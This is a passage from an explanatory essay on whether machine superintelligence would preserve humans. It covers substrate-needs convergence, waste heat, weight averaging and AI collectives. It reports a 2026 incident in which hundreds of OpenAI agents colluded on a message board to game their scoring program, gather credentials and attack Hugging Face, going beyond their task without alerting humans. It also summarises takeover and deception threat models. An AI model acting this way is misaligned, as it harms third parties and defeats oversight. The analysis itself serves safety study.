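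*Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports Lovelock's suggestion that the machines might cover large areas with mirrors. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.7 extra watts per square metre, or 1.9×10¹⁵ watts over the whole Earth. If each square metre of mirror sent an extra 100 watts back to space, cancelling this would take 19 million square kilometres of mirrors, an area larger than Russia. Putting sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere would be cheaper. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put roughly 15 million tonnes there and cooled the Earth by about half a degree for a year or so.

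Life also provides this service very slowly. The Sun brightens by about 1 per cent every 100 million years and, according to Discover, will overwhelm life's ability to compensate in about a billion years. A machine civilisation would hardly notice the benefit in any one century. But plants and soils hold about three times as much carbon as the air, and if everything died at once, their decay could warm the planet by several degrees. That is a reason not to destroy the living world quickly, but a weak reason to keep it for ever.

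Appleyard, the journalist who helped Lovelock finish the book, makes the stronger claim that silicon life alone could not maintain Gaia. He also reports Lovelock's point that a conifer stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day. But the tree cools itself by evaporating water, which a machine can do too. Lovelock wrote only that machines would need organic life "initially at least", and Powell quotes him as expecting that "organic Gaia will probably die" once the machines remake the planet to suit themselves.

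Even if machines did need organic life, they wouldn't need people. Forests and plankton cool the planet, while people have mostly been cutting down the forests and burning carbon. A machine that valued the living world only for its cooling might well keep the plankton and shut down our power stations.

Machines could also leave Earth. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, argues that they suit space far better than people do and could build their own industries on asteroids and other planets. Space has steady sunlight and nothing rusts there, though waste heat can escape only as radiation. If machines moved early, they might leave the Earth alone. But their first mines and chip plants would be here, so their effect on the living world would depend largely on how far they expanded before moving.

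### Substrate-needs convergence

The philosopher Forrest Landry and the researcher Remmelt Ellen reach the opposite conclusion from Lovelock's. They argue that machines able to maintain themselves would eventually kill all organic life, even if their makers had given them kind goals. Their name for this is substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the material a system consists of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps, which can be condensed to six:

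1. A self-maintaining superintelligence is a population of parts that it keeps repairing, replacing and retraining.
2. It cannot foresee everything that these changes will do.
3. Some changed parts will happen to act in ways that lead to more parts like them.
4. Those parts become more common, as in any process of natural selection.
5. Holding them back would take more control than any system can have.
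6. The conditions that suit machines are deadly to organic life, which therefore dies out as the machines spread.

Suppose one of 10,000 warehouse programs learns to order slightly too many spare robots. Its warehouse keeps running when others stop, so the system copies the program to more sites. More factories then make more robots, though no part of the system had that as a goal. Ellen's essay *The Control Problem* compares this to *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that breeds in cats and reaches them by making rats lose their fear of cats. The rat is far more capable than the parasite, but that doesn't protect it. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that the whole process would take less than 500 years.

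Ellen and several commenters agree that the claim about control is the crux. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* says that proving the claim is beyond its scope, and Ellen's essay omits the formal reasoning for brevity, so readers have to judge the claim on its plausibility.

One objection is that computers can copy information almost perfectly. A system can store a 256-bit checksum (a short number calculated from a file) with each copy of its goals. A random change has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of leaving the checksum the same, whereas cells make a lasting error about once in every billion letters of DNA. Ellen replies that checksums work for bits but not for behaviour. This is a good reply, because the warehouse program has learned something without any of its bits being corrupted, and a system that prevented its parts from learning would not be very intelligent.

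A better objection is that incomplete control can be enough. Suppose a variant multiplies 1 per cent faster than its competitors. Starting at one in a million, it would take about 1,400 generations to make up half the population. If inspectors find and remove 2 per cent of its copies in each generation, its numbers relative to its competitors change by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, per generation, and it dies out. Ellen would answer that inspection favours variants the inspectors miss, as the immune system favours cancers it cannot detect. But elephants have far more cells than people and seem to die of cancer less often, so defences can keep up with size.

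The elephant comparison is also weak because evolution improved elephants' defences against cancer, which kills elephants, whereas a variant that crowded out only people would do the machine no harm. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues similarly that people have some hope of restraining their own industry because they depend on nature, and that AI would lack that incentive. Whether a superintelligence looked for such variants would therefore depend on whether it cared about people. A commenter on Ellen's essay argues that a superintelligence that did care, and had no rivals, would notice the danger and plan around it. This seems right to me as far as deliberate design can reach, but it makes the outcome depend on the machine's goals again, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

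What selection favours also depends on who does the selecting. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that because people select AI systems for usefulness, these systems lack the urge to seize resources that natural selection gave to animals, and are more likely to flatter their users than to fight them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a world in which AIs design their successors and people decide how much computing power each one gets. Reproductive success does not have to rise in this model and can fall to zero, but it reaches the highest level available if success has an upper limit and every AI has some minimum chance of producing a line of exact copies. Exact copying therefore prevents random drift, but it also helps a successful design to take over. Harris also finds that if fooling the human judges earns an AI extra computing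 power, evolution favours deception as well as ability.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, start from Butler's remark that machines will treat us kindly because they depend on us. In their model, AIs that have the same weights can all fail together, and people then choose which ones to restart. Helping people slows an AI's growth in normal times but makes people more likely to restart it after a crash. This works only if people can tell which AIs have helped them and the AIs can't easily restart themselves. Above a certain level of self-repair, selection favours no helpfulness, however well people choose. Butler's safeguard would therefore weaken as machines learned to do without human labour.

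Machines need conditions deadly to living things only in small spaces. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* cites the heat and chemicals used to make silicon wafers as evidence that machines need such conditions. But these stay inside sealed equipment, and people work a few metres away in air cleaner than an operating theatre's. Machines would threaten life mainly through the total amount of land and energy they used.

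### Waste heat and land

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would not have to hate people to kill them. If it kept building power stations and factories for as long as they were useful to it, the side effects could make the Earth unlivable. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, also expects extinction by default because AI could pursue its goals better without us.

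Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 2×10¹³ watts, and the Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Energy use would reach 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight after about six doublings, and 100 per cent after about thirteen.

The temperatures below assume that waste heat warms the planet about as much as the same number of watts trapped by carbon dioxide.

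| Doublings | Energy use in watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Rough effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×10¹³ | 0.02% | 0.03°C of warming |
| 6 | 1.3×10¹⁵ | 1% | 2°C of warming |
| 8 | 5×10¹⁵ | 4% | 8°C of warming |
| 10 | 2×10¹⁶ | 17% | close to runaway warming |
| 13 | 1.6×10¹⁷ | 137% | the oceans boil away |

Runaway warming starts well before the thirteenth doubling because there is a limit to how much heat a very moist atmosphere can send into space. In climate models, that limit is around 280 watts per square metre, and the Earth already absorbs about 235.

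At 2.3 per cent growth a year, energy use doubles every 30 years, so six doublings take 180 years. They would take seven years at the 14-month doubling time that Binder calculated for a fully automated economy. The calculation shows that rapid growth on the Earth's surface has to stop, move into space or change its energy source within a few doublings, but it doesn't predict that growth will continue for all six.

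Solar panels on the ground would avoid most of the extra heat, because they use sunlight that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. But at an average of 40 watts per square metre, supplying 1.2×10¹⁵ watts would take 30 million square kilometres of panels, about the area of Africa, and crops can't grow in their shade.

Machines would have their own reasons to stop the planet warming before the oceans boiled, as Lovelock argued, but they probably wouldn't act soon enough to protect people. With 8°C of warming, parts of the tropics would at times be too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. Many chips already run at 80°C, so their owners would mainly need better cooling.

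### Whether people would still be worth employing

Some economists are optimistic mainly because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose machines and people can both make parts and check reports.

| | Parts made in an hour | Reports checked in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

A machine makes ten fewer parts for every report it checks, and a person makes only one fewer. If the machine's owner gives a person five parts for each report they check, both gain. The owner saves five parts per report, and the person earns 50 parts in a ten-hour day instead of making ten.

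But the owner will never pay more than ten parts a report, because at that price the machine might as well do the checking. The person can earn at most 100 parts a day. Suppose the land that grows one person's food could instead hold solar panels that power enough machines to make 200 parts a day. Anyone renting that land to grow food would have to pay at least 200 parts a day, so the person couldn't afford to eat, even though they gain from every trade.

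The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that trade beats working alone with the same resources, but not that it provides a living wage. It also assumes that neither side can take what the other has. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after the tractor arrived, but the work wasn't worth the cost of feeding them. Ellen expects human labour to end up with negligible market value for similar reasons.

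People who owned the land would be much better off, since they could grow food on it or live on the rent. Some people might also earn money from work that customers want a human to do, such as singing at a wedding, though most of those customers would need an income themselves. People's survival would therefore depend more on property than on work, and their property would be secure only as long as the most powerful systems respected their ownership.

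### From "not needed" to "not kept"

People keep many things they don't need, such as cathedrals and pets, and machines might keep the living world in the same way. A machine civilisation would have reason to get rid of it only if keeping it took more resources than the machines thought it was worth. In the long run, it might take few. The Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation that could collect sunlight throughout the solar system would lose very little by leaving the Earth's share alone. The machines would have to give up more early on, when all their factories and most of the materials within easy reach were on Earth. A system that placed no value on living things would not give up even a tiny amount to keep them.

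Designers could try to make a machine intelligence value living things, including us. That value would be the most direct reason for machines to keep us, because it would still apply after we stopped being useful. It would also have to be the right value. A system that valued the survival of species might keep a few thousand people in a reserve, and one that valued human safety might confine people permanently.

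Scientific curiosity is a less dependable reason for machines to preserve life. Lovelock imagined machine scientists exhibiting live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. Living things contain the results of nearly four billion years of evolution, and destroying them before studying them would lose information that might be impossible to recover. But frozen samples and detailed records might satisfy much of that curiosity, and exhibiting live humans would require far fewer than eight billion people.

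A superintelligence might also be cautious because it could not rule out that a more powerful system existed, or that a stronger civilisation would one day judge it by how it had treated weaker ones. Lovelock was convinced that there are no aliens, and a machine that agreed with him would have less to fear. If he was wrong, a machine that had destroyed the life on its planet would find the evidence hard to hide. Tolley points out that a distant observer who found technology on a sterile planet might conclude that something had systematically wiped out the life there.

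## How copies of one system share what they learn

The claim that a superintelligence would be one network can mean four things. Of these, shared knowledge has the strongest technical argument, because one digital mind can pass on what it has learned without having to explain it.

People can't copy what they learn directly to one another. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) points out that brains have no direct interface for copying information. Language is a partial substitute. A Go player can draw on more than a lifetime of play, but only by studying games that earlier generations recorded and discussed.

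### Hinton's argument

Geoffrey Hinton thinks that digital systems escape this limit. His argument goes as follows:

1. Many copies of one neural network run on different machines, all with the same weights.
2. Each copy sees different data.
3. Each copy works out how it would change its weights to do better on its own data.
4. The copies average these changes, and every copy applies the average. They are then identical again, and each has learned from data that it never saw.

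In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Step 4 needs digital hardware because in mortal computation, one device's weights are useless to another.

He has also estimated how much more information copies can share than people can. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he estimated that a sentence contains about 100 bits and that people are lucky to exchange ten bits a second. In a podcast excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" each time they average. That is ten billion times as much as a sentence contains, and someone speaking at ten bits a second would need more than 3,000 years to say it.

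### What averaging does to a lesson

Suppose that *M* copies start with the same weights, *θ*, and train separately for a while, so that they end up with weights *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on up to *θ*M. The new shared weights are

*θ*new = *θ* + *α* × [(*θ*₁ − *θ*) + (*θ*₂ − *θ*) + … + (*θ*M − *θ*)]/*M*

Each term in round brackets is the distance one copy has moved, and *α* sets how far the shared weights follow the average move. If *α* is 1, the new weights are the average of all the copies' weights. Here is an example with two copies, three weights and *α* = 1.

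| | Start | Copy A | Copy B | Shared result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies learn the same thing | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Only copy A learns something | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| The copies learn opposite things | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

The shared lesson keeps its full strength, the lesson only A learned keeps half, and the opposite lessons cancel out. With a thousand copies, a lesson that only one of them learned would keep a thousandth of its strength. Raising *α* would strengthen it, but would also make the weights overshoot on everything the copies had learned in common.

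The same thing happens to a single model. If the copies average after every training step, the result is the same as if one model had processed all their data together, and a fact that appears in one document out of a thousand has little effect on that model either. Averaging therefore suits knowledge that many copies encounter, such as grammar or how to drive in rain. If one delivery robot discovers that a bridge has closed, sending the others a message would work much better.

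### How much of a trillion bits is knowledge

Hinton's ratio of 10¹⁰ compares the sizes of two messages, but most of the bits in a weight update are not useful knowledge. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion weights on machines that communicated over ordinary internet links. After every 30 training steps, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 weight changes, rounded to two bits each, and saved the remainder to add to its next update. The model still learned well, although each update used only about 0.22 bits per weight, including the bits identifying which weights had changed. That is more than 146 times smaller than a full update.

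A model's storage capacity sets a rough ceiling on the useful part. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight, which would be 3.6 trillion bits for a model with a trillion weights. If training took 4,000 exchanges, roughly as many as in the Covenant run, each exchange would add 900 million lasting bits on average. That is as much information as nine million sentences, so by this estimate the advantage is closer to a factor of ten million than ten billion.

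Even this isn't a like-for-like comparison. The sentence "those mushrooms are poisonous" can save a life with very few bits because the listener already knows what mushrooms and poison are.

The supply of data also limits what the copies can share. Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. A thousand copies can read the world's libraries a thousand times faster than one copy, but once they have read everything worth reading, more copies add nothing unless they can find new data, for example by running experiments.

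None of this cancels the advantage, because a factor of ten million is still enormous.

### Training across distant data centres

Averaging works only if the copies have the same architecture, so that a given weight does the same job in each. The copies must also have a common starting point, synchronise often enough that they don't drift too far apart, and have links that can carry the updates.

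In ordinary training the copies exchange updates at every step, and these exchanges have become one of the main costs of training large models, according to *Understanding Stability of Outer Nesterov Momentum on Stochastic Pseudo-Gradients* (2026). In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), a method in which each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before it shares anything. Eight groups that communicated 500 times less than usual produced a model about as good as one trained in the ordinary way. The method also uses momentum, which keeps the shared weights moving in directions common to recent averages and works much better than plain averaging.

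The first version of DiLoCo still made every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, describes a method that removes this wait. The method divides the model into 24 pieces. At each step, a central program collects one piece from whichever groups are ready, averages their copies and sends the result back. Groups that have processed more data count for more in the average. The method used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion weights. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that some chip failed every 26 seconds, a system split into eight groups did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the best conventional setup. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions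 of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

Sending a full update to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 53 minutes at 5 gigabits a second. The compression that Lidin and colleagues used would cut this to about 44 seconds. If compression works equally well at that size, data centres on the same continent would have enough bandwidth to train one very large model together.

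Nobody has publicly shown this at the largest scale. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, training Covenant-72B took about 5×10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and did better on several other tests. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller but more surprising run, in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days, joining and leaving as they pleased.

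Some results also look better than they are. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) notes that an earlier project claimed to beat centralised training but had made about eight times as many weight updates from the same amount of text. It also cites measurements of training spread over several continents, where delay limited scaling and the fees for moving data could exceed the cost of the computers.

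These methods reduce communication by letting the copies differ for a while. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper argues that training has been too strict about keeping every chip's weights the same. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronisation with an approximate kind that keeps disagreement between the copies low. The more loosely the copies are synchronised, the less accurate it is to say that they all know the same things at any given moment.

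A copy that accepts weight changes from another must also trust it, because it can't spot false information in a list of numbers the way it might in a sentence. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, so a validator tested whether each participant's update improved the model on small samples of text. The system also scaled the updates so no single participant could dominate the average. A superintelligence spread over machines it didn't fully control would need similar defences.

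### Merging models that were trained apart

Averaging two models can fail completely when they have different starting points, even if they have learned exactly the same thing. For example, two tiny networks, each with two internal units, might predict how uncomfortable the weather is from temperature, *T*, and dryness, *D*.

| | Unit 1 reads | Unit 1 counts for | Unit 2 reads | Unit 2 counts for | Output |
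|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | *T* | +2 | *D* | −2 | 2*T* − 2*D* |
| Network B | *D* | −2 | *T* | +2 | 2*T* − 2*D* |
| Average of the two | half *T*, half *D* | 0 | half *T*, half *D* | 0 | always 0 |

A and B give the same answer in all weathers, but they store what they learned in different units, so a network made by averaging their weights retains none of it. Real networks have thousands of units in each layer, and random starting weights determine which unit does which job.

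Engineers can sometimes fix this by reordering one network's units to match the other's. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues did this with separately trained image classifiers and could then average some of them with almost no loss of accuracy. But these networks were small, and the method works less well when the networks are narrow.

Merging is much easier when both models started from the same trained model. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues found in 2022 that averaging several versions of one image model, each fine-tuned (given further training) with different settings, could give better results than the best single version. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes merging as a way to combine models fine-tuned on different data or for different purposes, and notes that it closely resembles DiLoCo. The main difficulty is interference, where what one model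 learned cancels what another learned, as in the third row of the earlier example.

A reader's comment on Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* ranks pairs of AI systems by how much they have in common, from pairs that are identical bit for bit to pairs with different designs. A shortened version of that ranking shows what each pair could share.

| Relation between two systems | How they can share what they learn |
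|---|---|
| Same weights, different memories | messages, files and copied memories |
| Different weights, same trained ancestor | averaging, if they haven't drifted too far |
| Same design, different random starts | averaging after matching up their units, with mixed results |
| Different designs | messages, or learning to imitate each other's answers |

Hinton thinks people teach one another by imitation, which engineers call distillation, and he calls it slow and painful. Machines do it faster because a digital teacher can answer millions of questions and can give the probability of every possible next word instead of a single choice. Two rival superintelligences of different designs could therefore learn a lot from each other this way, but they couldn't simply average their weights.

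### Whether working copies learn

Everything so far has described training. As far as AI companies have disclosed, they still normally freeze a model's weights when they release it, as of late 2026. So a copy that spends the day solving a customer's problem ends the day with the same weights. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026), for example, treats training a model and serving it to users as separate jobs that compete for the same machines.

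Working copies share what they find out through text and files. An agent that discovers why a program keeps crashing can write the reason in a notes file, and the next copy to work on the program reads it first. People in an office share knowledge in much the same way, but a machine can read a book-length file in seconds. Notes also have some advantages over weight changes. They record a rare fact as fully as a common one, people can read them, and anyone can delete a wrong one.

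Companies can also use records of their models' work in the next round of training. In September 2025 the coding company Cursor said it was training its autocomplete model on how users responded to its suggestions and releasing new versions several times a day. This is close to what Hinton describes, except that one central process does the learning and the working copies only supply data.

There are good reasons not to let every copy change its own weights. A network that trains on something new tends to lose older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A copy that learned from one customer's private files might reveal them to another. Developers test a set of weights before they release it, and the results would soon go out of date if the weights kept changing. Users might also teach a copy bad habits, as they did in 2016 with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations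 on Twitter and was posting racist messages within a day.

Some researchers think these problems are worth solving. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far too complicated for any agent to learn in advance, so agents have to keep updating. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

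If he is right, copies could become less alike. Suppose one copy spends a year running a hospital while another runs a mine, and both learn all the time. Their weights might end up so far apart that averaging them would damage both. The owner could prevent this by synchronising them every hour, but then each copy would also receive a diluted version of everything the others had learned, most of it useless in a hospital. Experiments on averaging provide little evidence about such cases, because they usually give every copy the same kind of data. In *LACCO* (2026), for instance, all the copies draw random samples from one dataset. The original DiLoCo experiments did give each group a different category of web page, and the final model was about as good, but every group was still learning to predict web text.

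A superintelligence could keep its copies alike or let them specialise. It could probably do some of each, by giving every copy the same core weights and adding a small set of extra weights for each job. Engineers already add such extra weights to language models.

### A company staffed by copies

In a 2020 essay, Ngo expects that even if developers trained only one artificial general intelligence (AGI), they would copy it many times to get more work done and let the copies communicate so that they could share new knowledge. He calls the result a collective AGI and compares it to humanity. Millions of humans who learned from one another were clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees, though no single human was.

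Each member of Ngo's collective is intelligent by itself and could do many different jobs. The members may start out identical. They can also reorganise how they work together, whereas the parts of a single mind fit together more rigidly. But Ngo suspects this rigidity makes a single mind more efficient, since a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

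The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company built this way in *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He imagines an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose copies replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out smaller, specialised copies and then reabsorbs what they have learned. Besides averaging, it could use written summaries, direct exchange of the networks' internal signals, or precise edits to particular weights. The company could also copy successful teams whole, which Patel thinks would let companies evolve like living things. Human companies can't reproduce this way because their skills are in people's heads.

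Patel gives only a 25 per cent chance that this roughly describes how such firms will work. The copying part looks sound, since companies already run many copies of the same model, but the merging part is much more speculative. Nobody has shown that precise edits can add large amounts of new skill to a network without damaging its existing skills, and written summaries lose the detail that Patel says merging would preserve.

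Reading everything would also take a lot of work. If each of the 30,000 managers wrote 10,000 tokens of notes a day, mega-Sundar would have 300 million tokens to read. A model that could consider a million tokens at once would have to read them in 300 batches, and then something would have to combine the results. More computing power would help, but the central mind would still have to choose what to leave out. Patel himself suggests that keeping communication in words or something like them may be useful, since compressing a message forces the sender to work out what matters.

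He doesn't think one such company would necessarily take over the whole economy. Cheaper internal communication would let firms grow much larger, but a firm also needs some outside measure of whether its plans are working, and profits and losses provide one. A firm of copies needs this measure more than an ordinary firm does, because if every manager has the same mistaken idea of what customers want, nobody inside the company is likely to object.

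### Same weights, different goals

Patel claims that his company would have no principal-agent problem, in which employees may pursue their own interests instead of their employer's. He infers shared goals from shared knowledge, but that doesn't follow.

Identical copies of a system can work against each other. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. The same network chose the moves for both White and Black, and it tried to win for whichever side it was playing.

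Language models get much of their direction in a similar way, from instructions. The buyer and seller of a flat could each use a copy of the same model to negotiate. One copy would try to lower the price and the other to raise it, both drawing on the same knowledge of negotiating tactics. Averaging more of their experience into the shared weights would make both copies better negotiators, but their instructions would still give them opposing goals.

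Even identical instructions can produce conflict if they refer to the agent itself. Suppose every copy has the goal "keep my own project running" and there is only one spare GPU. The same wording then gives each copy a reason to claim the GPU for a different project.

Copies with different histories can also obstruct one another even when they want the same outcome. Suppose two of Patel's managers both want the company to make as much money as possible. One has spent months with battery engineers and is sure the company should buy lithium. The other has seen a confidential forecast that lithium prices will halve, and blocks the purchase. They could settle this by sharing their evidence, if each knew the other had something worth sharing. If someone had forged the forecast, the second manager, though honest, would be working against the company without knowing it.

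Training can make the copies' goals diverge further. In the collective Ngo describes, training adjusts each member according to its own results, so members learn to cooperate only when it benefits them individually. They may therefore have different goals, which Ngo thinks would probably make the collective less single-minded than one AGI of equal intelligence. He adds that competition between members could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour that none of them intended. Correcting such a group might be hard, because it's difficult to tell which member was responsible for what the group did.

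Still, shared weights make shared goals more likely. Training gives a model some dispositions that instructions change only slightly, and every copy has them. If training had accidentally produced a strong preference about the world at large, such as for more computers to exist, the copies negotiating over the flat might both act on it whenever they had the chance. They wouldn't need to have met, since each could guess the other's preference from its own. But a developer who discovered the preference in one copy would know that all the others had it, and could retrain them all at once.

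## How networks of AI agents behave today

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages and then attacked another company together. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, so the incident shows what copies may do once they can talk to each other. The two detailed accounts of it are a technical report by OpenAI, which built and ran the agents, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the second, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

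### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises. It gave an exercise to each of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises are impossible to solve in the intended way. Some agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave notes for one another.

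Between 8 and 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards.

The agents quickly became "one network" in the first sense, that of being connected. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Shared knowledge probably helped. METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense on their own, perhaps because the writer and the reader were copies of the same model doing similar work. Two agents also seem to have independently invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart, and others then copied the idea from the board.

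It's harder to say whether the agents had shared goals. METR had an AI model sort the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in its busiest hour. Most of the agents had several reasons, and METR didn't have time to check the sorting carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
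| Credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the exercise was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these reasons are compatible with self-interest. Each agent had its own exercise to pass, and a general way to fool the scoring program would have helped them all. Neighbours can similarly repair a shared road out of self-interest, without caring where the others are driving.

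But some agents helped the others more than self-interest explains. They volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own exercises, because the results would help the others. The volunteers often gave up little, since many thought they had already lost their chance of passing. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". But another agent, which had a very large remaining budget, agreed to end its run early after others pressed it. Another, which had invented one type of experiment, cancelled its own a few minutes before the end because it thought the risk to its exercise was too high. So the agents cared about the group to different degrees, although nearly all of them were copies of one model.

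No single agent was in control. The most prominent early coordinator took over its projects from an agent that was working on the same exercise but had less budget left, and that sent it a file of notes. The coordinator then issued hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of those posted on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. But other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Participation rose from about 20 per cent of the agents on the board to over 90 per cent within hours, after one agent posted a promising result and another reproduced it. Only a quarter of the joiners in METR's sample mentioned an assignment, so most seem to have joined because the attack looked promising, not because they were told to.

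The agents also disagreed, and they developed conventions for asking others to hold off and for vetoing plans. One agent asked the board whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent obeyed. The conventions didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step and then went ahead, and another found that somebody had changed its work despite its request to hold off. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had written them, a precaution that parts of a single mind would hardly need.

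About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, probably more because of timing than dissent. Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours before it, over 90 per cent joined, so at most 53 held back. Most of the other 450 or so non-joiners had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late to play much part in it.

METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Many others wrote that the attack was outside their task or ethically doubtful, but mostly carried on. METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. This counts against any plan that relies on copies of a model to report each other.

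The agents may have cooperated so readily because of their training. OpenAI says that it trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and that this training overlapped with a period when agents were already using improvised message boards. Nobody ran the same exercises with unrelated models, or with copies that lacked this training, so the incident can't show how much of the cooperation came from sharing the same weights.

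The group didn't control the machines it ran on, either. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. METR suspects some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

### When several agents do better than one

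Controlled studies can measure whether a group of agents gets more done than a single agent. The broadest, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), tested 260 combinations of task, model and arrangement, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents under a central coordinator, agents talking among themselves, and a mixture of the last two. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and computing power.

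In an earlier version of the study, which covered 180 combinations, teams of AI agents helped on some tasks and hurt on others, depending on how well the team's arrangement suited the task.

| Task | Result compared with a single agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 80.9% better with a central coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9.2% better when agents talked among themselves, 0.2% better with a coordinator |
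| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39 to 70% worse with every kind of team |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. A plan is harder to divide when its steps depend on one another, and every message between agents takes computing power that a single agent could use to think. Teams also gained little or nothing on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. If that pattern holds for much more capable systems, a superintelligence may have less use for teamwork than today's agents do, at least on tasks that one copy can finish in time.

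Large groups also put more effort into coordination. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured how many tokens agents used when they built web applications together. Token use per agent fell until groups reached about eight agents, then rose. The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the group, from 28 among 8 agents to 719,400 among 1,200. A shared message board avoids separate conversations between all those pairs, but agents still have to read it. In July, the board's top-level message list grew to 14 megabytes, which is one reason agents set up mailboxes.

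In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues examined how teams of AI agents go wrong. Expert annotators read records of several popular multi-agent systems at work and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, breakdowns between agents, and weak checking of results. Roughly a third of the failures were breakdowns between agents, such as one agent withholding information that another needed, ignoring what another had told it, or guessing when it should have asked.

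The agents in these systems typically ran the same model and worked on the same assigned task. They were connected, shared knowledge and, at least nominally, had the same goal, but they still got in each other's way. Many of the failures came from bad design, which people can fix, so they don't show that agents will always coordinate badly.

### Whether copies favour one another

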